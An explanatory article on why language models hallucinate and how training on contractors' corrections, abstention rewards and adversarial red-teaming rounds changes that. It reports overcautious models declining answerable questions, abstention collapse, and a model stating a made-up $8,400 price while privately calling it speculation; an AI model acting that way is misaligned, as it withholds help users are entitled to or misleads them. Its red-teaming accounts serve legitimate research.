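Over many similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing the true answer equals the share of raters who chose it. If 90% choose it, the true answer scores about 2.2 points higher than the false one. If 60% do, it scores only 0.4 higher. If a fluent falsehood persuades most raters and only 40% choose the true answer, the false answer scores 0.4 higher. Engineers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In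 the 40% case, the model gets a higher score by stating the falsehood.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so the reward model has no fixed score that means "true". If both answers in a pair are false, one is still recorded as better. According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman identified a related weakness in the reward model that OpenAI used in 2023. The model predicted which answer was better but gave little indication of how much better or more correct that answer was.

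### A question with a marking rule

In reinforcement learning with an answer key, the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores each one. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A common method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.

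The marking rule decides whether the model can learn to abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group of two answers, one an abstention and the other a hallucination. If the program gives −1 to everything except a correct answer, both get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If abstentions get 0 instead, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The abstention then has a normalized score of +1 and the hallucination −1, so training favours the abstention.

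The contractor's main contribution here is the answer key. If the key is wrong, the program will reward the same falsehood every time the model produces it. Reinforcement learning also can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. Goldberg notes that a model may never say "I don't know", and suggests teaching it to do so by imitation first.

A short answer either matches the answer key or doesn't, but a long one can mix true and false claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that penalises any incorrect content in an answer, however well written. Training with this reward reduced hallucinations in both short and long answers, whereas training the same kind of model to score well with a general-purpose AI judge increased them in long answers.

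### Why a true correction can teach the wrong lesson

The best correction depends on what the model has already learned. Schulman explained why in a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder. He said a language model contains a kind of knowledge graph, or network of facts, from the first stage of training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use it.

Suppose a contractor writes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer "Sci-Fi". The model almost certainly has this fact encoded already, so it learns to state facts it has encoded. The contractor then asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and writes "Solo". This is also correct, but if the model doesn't have the fact encoded, it learns to give an answer it has no basis for. It could then make up answers to other questions.

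Goldberg adds that a model can also learn to abstain when it does know the answer, if developers train it to copy a different model that lacks the fact and says so. Contractors face the same problem because they can't see what the model learned in pretraining.

Before ChatGPT existed, Leo Gao argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that a model trained to imitate people also imitates their confidence, without having the knowledge that justified it. The model guesses at what it doesn't know, then treats the guess as an observed fact. Gao thought the worst part was that the model gives no sign that anything was missing.

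The argument depends on how the model generalises. As Goldberg points out, a model that lacks a fact might just memorise the contractor's answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Training does harm if the model learns a general habit of answering. But developers fine-tune models to teach them general habits from a limited number of examples.

Schulman's remedy was to include examples in which the model expresses uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits a mistake. The model would learn how to do these things through imitation and when to do them through reinforcement learning.

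### Testing Schulman's argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on a version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. To find out which facts were already in the model, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled at random. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions and correct answers, each with a different share of unknown facts.

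The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point where the model did best on separate questions, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because it had learned few of them. With longer training, accuracy on new questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the training set was unknown. When the whole set was unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Much of that loss came from facts the model had previously known well, on which its accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

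Learning unknown facts about one subject also increased the model's errors on other kinds of questions. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give ungrounded answers, as Schulman had predicted.

They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model trained on the half-unknown set then answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for the model that always answered. The change removed more than half of the errors, but also about one in six correct answers.

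Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time produced the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Corrections may therefore be most useful for facts the model recalls inconsistently.

Two years later, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the damage in small Qwen and Llama models. As a model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew, which were left out of the fine-tuning data, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed high when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts.

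To find the cause, the researchers taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts, the realistic names had reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than four. If the damage came from a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should have caused it.

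With 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues tested names between realistic ones and pure codes by replacing parts of the realistic names with pieces of code. The more closely the model's internal representation of an invented place resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names. They conclude that learning about the invented Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about places like Milan.

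This evidence counts against Schulman's explanation of the forgetting but doesn't refute his argument. Invented facts may behave differently from real ones, which is why the 2024 study avoided them. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on facts the models had known before, whereas Schulman was mainly concerned with questions that models had never been able to answer.

Other results support him on those questions. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions much as the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data were answered. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, to imitate correct answers. Before this training, it abstained on about 15% of questions across four tests and got 53% wrong. Afterwards it never abstained and got 75% wrong. Fine-tuning can apparently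 make a model forget facts it had learned and also stop abstaining on questions it can't answer.

Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to limit the forgetting. One is to keep a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalise the model when its predictions move away from the copy's. This cut the loss from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The other is to update only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different places in the text. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Both methods also reduced forgetting on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples.

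### Choosing and checking the correction

A developer can test a model's knowledge by asking it the same question many times. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and classed the question as beyond the model's knowledge if all of them were wrong. For one of their comparison models, they replaced the correct answers to those questions with "I don't know".

This check is less reliable when the answer is easy to guess. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and guesses evenly across the year, it still has about a 50% chance of hitting the right date at least once in 256 attempts, and the developer would then wrongly conclude that it had learned the date. A lucky guess is far less likely for a dissertation title. Too few attempts can cause the opposite mistake. A model that gives the right title 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of never giving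 it in 16 attempts.

The same item may therefore need different corrections for different models. A large model that sometimes recalls the title of Kalai's dissertation should be trained on the real title, while a small one that never does might do better if trained to abstain. If the model can search the web, it may be better to train it to look up the title in the catalogue and cite the catalogue. This is much less of a problem when the prompt includes a document, because the answer should come from the text and not from the model's memory.

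Even when contractors are given a document to work from, they may add something it doesn't support. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton et al., 2022) examined Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one crowd worker received a short passage and was supposed to use it when replying. Two linguists judged 200 of the replies and found that 19.7% were entirely hallucinated and 42.3% partly so, or 62% in total. Non-expert judges found hallucinations in 74.4% of a sample of 4,000 replies.

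For these figures, Dziri and colleagues counted anything that the passage did not support as hallucination, including true statements and personal opinions. About half of the hallucinated content in Wizard of Wikipedia was opinions, feelings and experiences, which are natural in a conversation. But a model trained on such replies can learn to add unsupported material. GPT-2, a model from 2019, hallucinated in 81% of its replies after training on this collection. Another model, designed to stay close to the passage, hallucinated in 36%, but 42% of its replies didn't fit the conversation, often because it had copied the passage.

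A developer who pays for corrected answers should check them as carefully as the model's original answers. A contractor who fixes a wrong date may also add a sentence from memory to make the reply more pleasant to read, and the model will be trained on that sentence as part of the correct answer.

### When abstaining pays

With reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which questions the model should decline. The marking rule can make abstaining worthwhile whenever the model is unlikely to be right. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is

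p − λ(1 − p)

Answering pays only if this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. With λ = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. The developer can also give a small reward, a, for abstaining, which raises the threshold to (a + λ)/(1 + λ). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

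Following the threshold is the best policy for a model that can estimate p accurately. Kalai and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring because training often treats "I don't know" as no better than an error. But a model has to learn the policy from rewards rather than calculate the threshold, and experiments show that this learning can go wrong.

### Experiments with penalties

Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers isn't enough to make it abstain when it should. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

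Training had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties (λ) for wrong answers. With no penalty, 11.4% of its answers were wrong. With λ = 1, 6.25% were wrong and 87.6% were still correct. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, the λ = 10 model is still the better choice, averaging 0.35 points a question, while the model trained without a penalty loses about 0.25.

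These were reasoning mistakes, whereas a contractor's hallucination tasks are closer to questions about facts. When Wei and colleagues used λ = 1 and gave Llama 3.1 8B retrieved documents, its wrong answers on one test fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without documents, its average error rate across four tests fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Nearly all the improvement without documents came from the model abstaining instead of answering wrongly.

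Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, got a worse result from the same rewards. Early in training, many groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. In such a group, the abstentions always score above average, so training reinforces them before the model has found the right answer. If the model comes to abstain on everything, all its rewards are equal and it stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

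Their own method rewards abstention only when no answer in the group is correct. Otherwise, it penalizes abstaining as much as an error. Training begins with a stage that mainly rewards correct answers. The table compares this method with others on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. All results are for Llama 3.1 8B answering without documents.

| Training method, as tested by Gao and colleagues | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
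|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Imitating correct answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Imitating correct answers, with "I don't know" for uncertain questions | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Preference pairs based on repeated sampling | 28.7% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| Rewards of +1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
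| Gao and colleagues' adjusted rewards | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Imitating correct answers barely improved accuracy and eliminated abstentions, roughly as expected from Schulman's argument. The adjusted rewards produced almost eight points more correct answers than the fixed ones, but also about five points more errors. They are better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. In medicine, a developer might reasonably prefer the model trained with fixed rewards, which abstains more.

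The preference pairs in this comparison came from the model's own samples, not from contractors, so the table doesn't show how well human preferences would have worked.

### Why failures alone can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for this kind of collapse in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. A model is at risk when its overall accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ), because answering every question would then lose points on average. Hard questions then push it towards abstaining. Because the model uses much of the same internal machinery to decide whether to answer any question, it also becomes more likely to abstain on easy ones.

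Once the model almost never answers, it almost never earns a reward for being right, so it has little to learn from. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model can't be relied on to pull it back, because Che and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this pull weakens by the same factor as the reward signal. The average reward can rise throughout, from a negative number towards zero, so the training chart appears to show progress.

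They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 100% to less than 1%. The model could still give the right answers, and did so 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to reply. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions, it kept answering the easy ones. In a single run with a larger model of seven billion parameters, the probability also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

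This matters for contractors' data because confirmed failures are, by selection, questions the model answers badly. Suppose a model gets 10% of such questions right and 90% of ordinary ones. With λ = 1, answering every question loses points overall if failures make up more than half of the training questions, and with λ = 4, if they make up more than an eighth. A developer can avoid this by including enough questions the model answers well.

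GRPO can also cancel the developer's chosen penalty for wrong answers. If a group of eight attempts has seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's adjusted reward after dividing by the standard deviation is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone correct answer would get +2.65. Because these adjusted rewards are equal in size, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even though a penalty of 9 should require 90%. This happens only when the model already abstains on most attempts in a group.

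Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every training question and report its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold and hides answers whose confidence falls below it. The score for c is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this score is highest when c equals the true probability that the answer is right.

The score isn't sufficient by itself, because a model can get a perfect 1 by always answering incorrectly and reporting zero confidence. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages only 0.79. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers, which they set at 2 in their experiments. This raises the second model's average to 1.39, while the model that is always wrong still gets 1.

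With this method, the share of questions that the smaller model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But the researchers used a separate program to read the model's confidence from its internal state, and did not test whether it could state its confidence in words. They also built the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and required the model to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. A chatbot that can express doubt in the middle of a reply might behave differently.

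Mohamadi and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On mathematics problems, their models trained with penalties scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence, whenever the scoring penalized wrong answers. Training failed in one case, where a penalty of 20 on logic puzzles taught the model to abstain on everything. With a penalty of 10 on the same puzzles, abstentions on easy problems briefly reached 97% before falling to 10%. Penalties can therefore work, but developers have to monitor how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

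### What developers have disclosed

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used contractors to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The contractors wrote answers for the model to imitate and ranked several of its answers to the same prompt. OpenAI turned the rankings into preference pairs for training a reward model. While collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, but it reversed this priority for the final evaluation. In the training data, a useful but partly false answer could therefore rank above a truthful but less useful one.

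DeepMind's work on Sparrow, also from 2022, made more direct use of failures. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues gave participants one rule at a time and asked them to make the chatbot break it. They used the resulting judgments to train a model to predict when a reply broke a rule, and made its predictions part of Sparrow's reward. Sparrow could also show passages from a web search, so people could check whether the evidence supported its answer.

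The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in 2023, describes two ways of turning hallucinations into preference data. For errors about the world, OpenAI took ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and collected further comparisons to train its reward models. For errors about a supplied text, GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in one of its own answers, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. If it found no more hallucinations, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a preference pair.

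When Meta fine-tuned the Llama 3 models in 2024, it tried to keep the examples consistent with what the models had learned in the first stage of training, according to Gekhman and colleagues. Several of Wei's co-authors work at Meta, but their paper reports research experiments and doesn't show that Meta uses the same rewards in its products.

More recent documents have similar gaps. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 presents the crowdworkers' search for false statements as a test of honesty but doesn't specify whether similar conversations were also used for training. The leaked Project Lily guides don't show how much weight accuracy gets in the final reward.

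The *GPT-4 Technical Report* explicitly withholds details of how OpenAI built its datasets and trained the model. Outsiders can therefore learn that OpenAI used flagged falsehoods to train GPT-4's reward models, but not how much this improved GPT-4.

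## What repeated rounds of breaking and retraining achieve

After training a model on its failures, a developer can send the new version back to contractors to attack again. Suppose contractors find that a model makes up page numbers in references. The developer trains it on corrected references, and the contractors attack the new version. If it no longer gets page numbers wrong, they have to look for other errors, such as invented co-authors, and those failures go into the next round of training. Researchers call this dynamic adversarial data collection, because the model changes while people attack it.

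A retrained model may stop repeating its old mistakes but make new ones when people change tactics. It may also resist attackers without getting better for ordinary users. The experiments that best distinguish these outcomes date from 2019 to 2021 and used models that sort text into a few categories or copy answers out of a passage, not chatbots that write their own replies.

### The first experiments

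In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues tried the loop on a classifier that labelled messages as offensive or safe. Crowd workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but hoped the classifier would mark as safe. They could earn five points per round, with two tries at each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier, and workers then had to beat both the new version and the original.

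The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the third round, 65% of the messages that workers tried got past the original classifier but not the latest one, and 18% got past both.

The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. A classifier trained on this ordinary data scored 42 out of 100 on the attackers' messages, compared with 68 for the one trained on attacks. The score combines how many offensive messages a classifier catches with how often the messages it flags are offensive. The classifier trained on attacks did slightly worse on the ordinary messages, scoring 84 against 88.

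Retraining also caused more false alarms. When the original classifier flagged a Wikipedia comment as offensive, it was right 85% of the time. After three rounds this fell to 71%, although the classifier caught slightly more of the offensive comments. A chatbot has a similar problem if training on its hallucinations makes it decline questions it could have answered.

Workers found it easier to beat the best of these classifiers when they could reply within a conversation, and their average score rose to 2.89. One worker, replying to someone who had mentioned a job at a gas station, wrote about following a dream "to not work in a gas station". No word in the message is offensive, and the classifier had been trained only on single messages.

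*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a task closer to hallucination. The model reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A contractor does much the same when checking a summary against an article. Crowd workers wrote statements to fool the model, and a failure counted only if two other people agreed on the right label.

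The fooling rate was 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text, and on Wikipedia passages alone the rate fell to 6.9%. Workers needed an average of 3.4 tries per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the later ones. But after the first round the researchers also replaced BERT with a stronger model, RoBERTa, so the new training data was not the only reason for the fall.

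As the model improved, a smaller share of its apparent failures was real. Other people confirmed about 62% of them in the first round, but only about half in the second and third. The same effect makes wrong answer keys more common among a strong model's apparent failures.

Training on all three rounds raised BERT's accuracy on the third-round test from 29%, which is below chance, to 46%. RoBERTa's scores on two older, ordinary tests hardly changed. The attacks also helped when they replaced some of the ordinary training data, so the benefit did not come simply from having more examples.

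However, some weaknesses remained after retraining. RoBERTa got only 44% of the third-round test right, while XLNet, which workers had not tried to fool, got 48% after the same training. Nie and colleagues concluded that workers had found kinds of statements that RoBERTa struggles with, and that more examples alone cannot fix this weakness. They were also unsure how to apply their method to models that generate text.

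### Gains that did not reach ordinary questions

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on whether the gains extend beyond adversarial tests. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either with a model to fool or without one. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions. Workers with a model got another 15 cents each time they fooled it, so they could double their pay.

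The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. On an older adversarial test, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 22% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 13% after training on ordinary questions. But on 12 datasets from other sources, the ordinary questions were usually better for training. BERT did significantly better with them on nine, and by more than ten percentage points on six. On biomedical questions, it got 35% exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 24% after training on the questions that had fooled BERT.

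Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random selection of the attackers' questions, including those the model had answered correctly. This usually worked better than training only on the successful attacks. On SQuAD, a widely used reading test, BERT got 43% of answers exactly right after training on successful attacks, 52% after training on the random selection and 56% after training on ordinary questions. A developer who keeps only the questions the model got wrong may therefore be discarding useful data.

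One reason is that the bonus changed what people asked. Of 1,130 ordinary questions that the researchers set aside for evaluation, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT. Workers had probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and asked about them less. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

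The attacks did less harm when the researchers mixed them with 23,000 existing questions. The results were then comparable to those from ordinary data on more of the 12 datasets, though ordinary data still often did better.

### Twenty rounds

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of attacks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, thought more rounds might produce broader improvements, so they ran 20. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, taken from old books, on subjects such as the physicist Michael Faraday's childhood and an experiment on yellow fever. Workers wrote statements about a passage, and a classifier decided whether the passage showed each statement to be true.

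The researchers collected statements in three ways, with different workers for each. In the first, workers wrote without a model. In the second, they tried to fool a classifier that stayed the same. In the third, they tried to fool a classifier that the researchers retrained after each round on everything collected so far. Each method produced 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total. Workers who tried to fool a classifier earned a bonus when a statement fooled it and passed a later check.

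To check each statement, at least three other workers labelled it without seeing the writer's label. If all three agreed, the researchers kept the statement. Otherwise they asked two more people and kept it only if four of the five agreed. They also removed any statement that more than one person flagged as spam or badly written.

To test the results, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten passages without using a model. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 that people found ambiguous. On the rest, individual crowd workers were right 93.2% of the time.

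After four rounds, the classifier trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate, but its accuracy then levelled off while the others kept improving. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on attacks against a changing model was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. The accuracy of the classifier trained on attacks against an unchanging model was between the two.

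The unchanging classifier also makes the fooling rates easier to interpret. A falling rate can mean that the classifier has improved, or that workers have become less skilled or lost interest. Workers fooled the unchanging classifier at a roughly constant rate throughout, while the rate for the retrained one fell, so retraining is the most likely explanation.

The table compares the statements each method produced. Its last column shows the results of training ALBERT, a newer model that workers had not attacked, on each collection.

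| What workers faced | Statements that passed the checks | Average length in words | Labels a model could guess without the passage | ALBERT's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 7,684 | 10.1 | 75.4% | 83.1% |
| An unchanging model | 7,102 | 10.9 | 69.3% | 84.6% |
| A model retrained each round | 6,911 | 12.1 | 69.7% | 85.8% |

Wallace and colleagues attribute the eventual gains to more varied and complex statements. In the last round, a worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was called Margaret. A worker facing the retrained classifier wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which a reader can confirm only by working through the family's relationships. The attacks' labels were also harder to guess from the wording alone, so a classifier had more reason to learn from the passage. The researchers suggest that a small set of such varied, difficult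 statements is hard to learn from, which would explain why ordinary data was better at first.

Each statement in the adversarial collection cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because it took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues argue that the adversarial statements were still better value, since adding more ordinary ones eventually made little difference.

### Why the results may not apply to chatbots

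The classifier had almost 700 training statements for each passage, and the main test used the same passages. On two tests based on other texts, all three ways of collecting data gave similar results, and none clearly improved on the original classifier. Twenty rounds therefore improved accuracy on new statements about familiar passages but did not overcome the problem that Kaushik and colleagues had found with other material. This matters for chatbots because contractors could never write 700 prompts about every subject people ask about.

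The classifier also had only two answers to choose from, so other workers could confirm its failures fairly easily. A chatbot can write a paragraph in which nine claims are true and one is false. It can also avoid an error by declining to answer or being vague, which the classifier could not do.

A classifier that learns to count Faraday's relatives may get better at counting other people's relatives, but teaching a chatbot one corrected fact rarely helps it with other facts. Repeated rounds of breaking and retraining can reduce hallucinations about rare facts beyond the corrected ones only if the model learns a general habit, such as checking a source or abstaining when it doesn't know.

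Developers also replace their models, and the failures they collected from an old model may be less useful for a new one. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors after training on the attacks against the changing classifier than after training on ordinary statements. The reduction was 26% for the kind of model that workers had attacked.

### Harder to break, but for harmful replies

In its 2022 red-teaming study, Anthropic applied a version of the loop to models that write their own replies. The study's 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used the choices from attacks on one model to train reward models, then used the reward models to build versions meant to be safer. Workers then attacked those versions too.

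Larger models trained with RLHF were harder to break, according to the reward model's score for how harmless their replies were. The other kinds of model showed no such trend. But RLHF had trained these models to score well on the same reward model, so the measure favoured them. The attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size.

The hardest models to break generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that the reward model rated least harmful. Anthropic thought these models might have been hard to break because their replies tended to be evasive. An evasive chatbot would also hallucinate less, even if it had learned no new facts.

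The attackers were looking for harmful output, not falsehoods. Some asked for people's personal details, and the models gave addresses that Anthropic found to be neither real nor accurate. An invented address is the kind of failure a contractor hopes to find in a hallucination project, but in a study of harm it is less serious than a real one. A model could therefore become safer by this study's standard without becoming more truthful.

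Kalai and colleagues cite separate studies in which RLHF and similar methods reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A developer can correct many popular myths with a limited number of examples, but obscure facts are far too numerous to cover one by one.

### Whether fixes carry over to new subjects

More recent experiments train language models to abstain from answering and then test them on other subjects. They usually train the model once instead of having people repeatedly break it between rounds of retraining, so they show whether one round of fixes carries over to those subjects but not what many rounds would achieve.

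*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained small models on questions whose answers depend on time, then tested whether they abstained appropriately on unrelated questions. It reports that very little carried over. Training the models to imitate answers to the harder time questions improved only the seven-billion-parameter model on the unrelated questions. Reinforcement learning made the models overconfident.

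The difficulty of the training questions also mattered. A model of 1.5 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning on easy questions about time also did well on hard ones, but training on hard questions did not improve its performance on easy ones. *When Silence Is Golden* suggests that the small model earned too few useful rewards from the hard set. A dataset made up only of prompts the model fails on could cause the same problem. When training used imitation instead, training on hard questions sometimes gave better results on easy ones than training on easy questions did.

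Other studies report more encouraging results. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information was missing. In the paper's own tests, the model declined unanswerable questions more often in all eight subject areas, and its accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same or improved slightly. Gao and colleagues found that their adjusted rewards also worked on other subjects and formats, where competing methods lost a lot of accuracy or failed to reduce hallucinations.

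*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained small Qwen models on a single unanswerable problem for ten steps. It compared them with models trained on 1,125 problems, on four sets of mathematics questions and three other subjects. It concludes that one example is enough to change when a model abstains. This suggests a developer may not need thousands of similar failures to change this habit, though the change doesn't necessarily make the model abstain on the right questions.

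Fixes for related failures can survive a change of wording and format. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods and data to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not used, in conversations with several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But a model can learn not to flatter people without learning any facts, so these results may not extend to hallucinations about obscure subjects.

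### Models that decline too much

An outside test of Abstain-R1 gave a less favourable result. *DeclineCraft* (2026) used 1,000 questions to test three models trained to abstain. Some of the questions had no answer in either the supplied documents or general knowledge. All three models declined more of the unanswerable questions than the models they were built from, but they also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. Abstain-R1 scored 44.9% overall, below the original Qwen model's 49.1%. Much of the loss came from declining questions that other models answered correctly.

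The other two models were trained with a method called Trust-Align. The smaller one declined 395 answerable questions. These were only slightly harder than average: other systems got 65.7% of them right on average, compared with 68.5% of all the answerable questions. When the smaller model did answer, it was right 52.2% of the time, hardly better than the 50.3% of the model it was built from. It had learned to decline more often but not to pick out the questions it was likely to get wrong.

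Part of this comes from a difference in rules. Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents don't contain the answer, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts correct answers from memory. Abstain-R1 was trained without documents. A contractor who marks every answer the documents don't support as a hallucination may be following one product's instructions, but the same labels could make another product's model overcautious.

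### Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June 2026, reports that the model hallucinates less than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it pays crowd workers to compare answers and carry out adversarial testing to improve its models, but the card does not separate the effect of this work from that of other changes in training.

Anthropic asked the models factual questions on 41 topics without web search. The table shows the results for the two Sonnet models and two Claude models that are more capable. The card gives some of these percentages, and the others can be calculated from its net scores, which are correct answers minus wrong ones.

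| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 49% | About 16% | 35.0% | About 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 58% | About 21% | 21.2% | About 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 73% | 5.7% | 20.9% | 22% |

Sonnet 5 gave fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 4.6, but also slightly fewer correct ones. It declined more questions than any earlier model in Anthropic's comparison. It was somewhat more reliable when it did answer, so the extra abstentions were not random. Mythos 5 was wrong less often than Sonnet 5 and declined far fewer questions, so a model with more knowledge can reduce both errors and abstentions.

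Before Sonnet 5's release, people who tried it inside Anthropic complained of "excessive hedging" on factual questions and information-extraction tasks. Outside testers still noticed occasional hallucinations. Anthropic warns that the second half of the training run showed signs of being unhealthy, which may partly explain the results on factual questions.

Some of the training may even have encouraged hallucinations. When Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, it saw a clear increase in made-up information, especially on tasks that the model did not have enough information to solve. In one case, a user wanted the total price of three water heaters and asked for only a dollar figure. The model had no access to the catalogue or the shop's prices. It wrote in its reasoning that its estimates were "pure speculation", but it answered $8,400.

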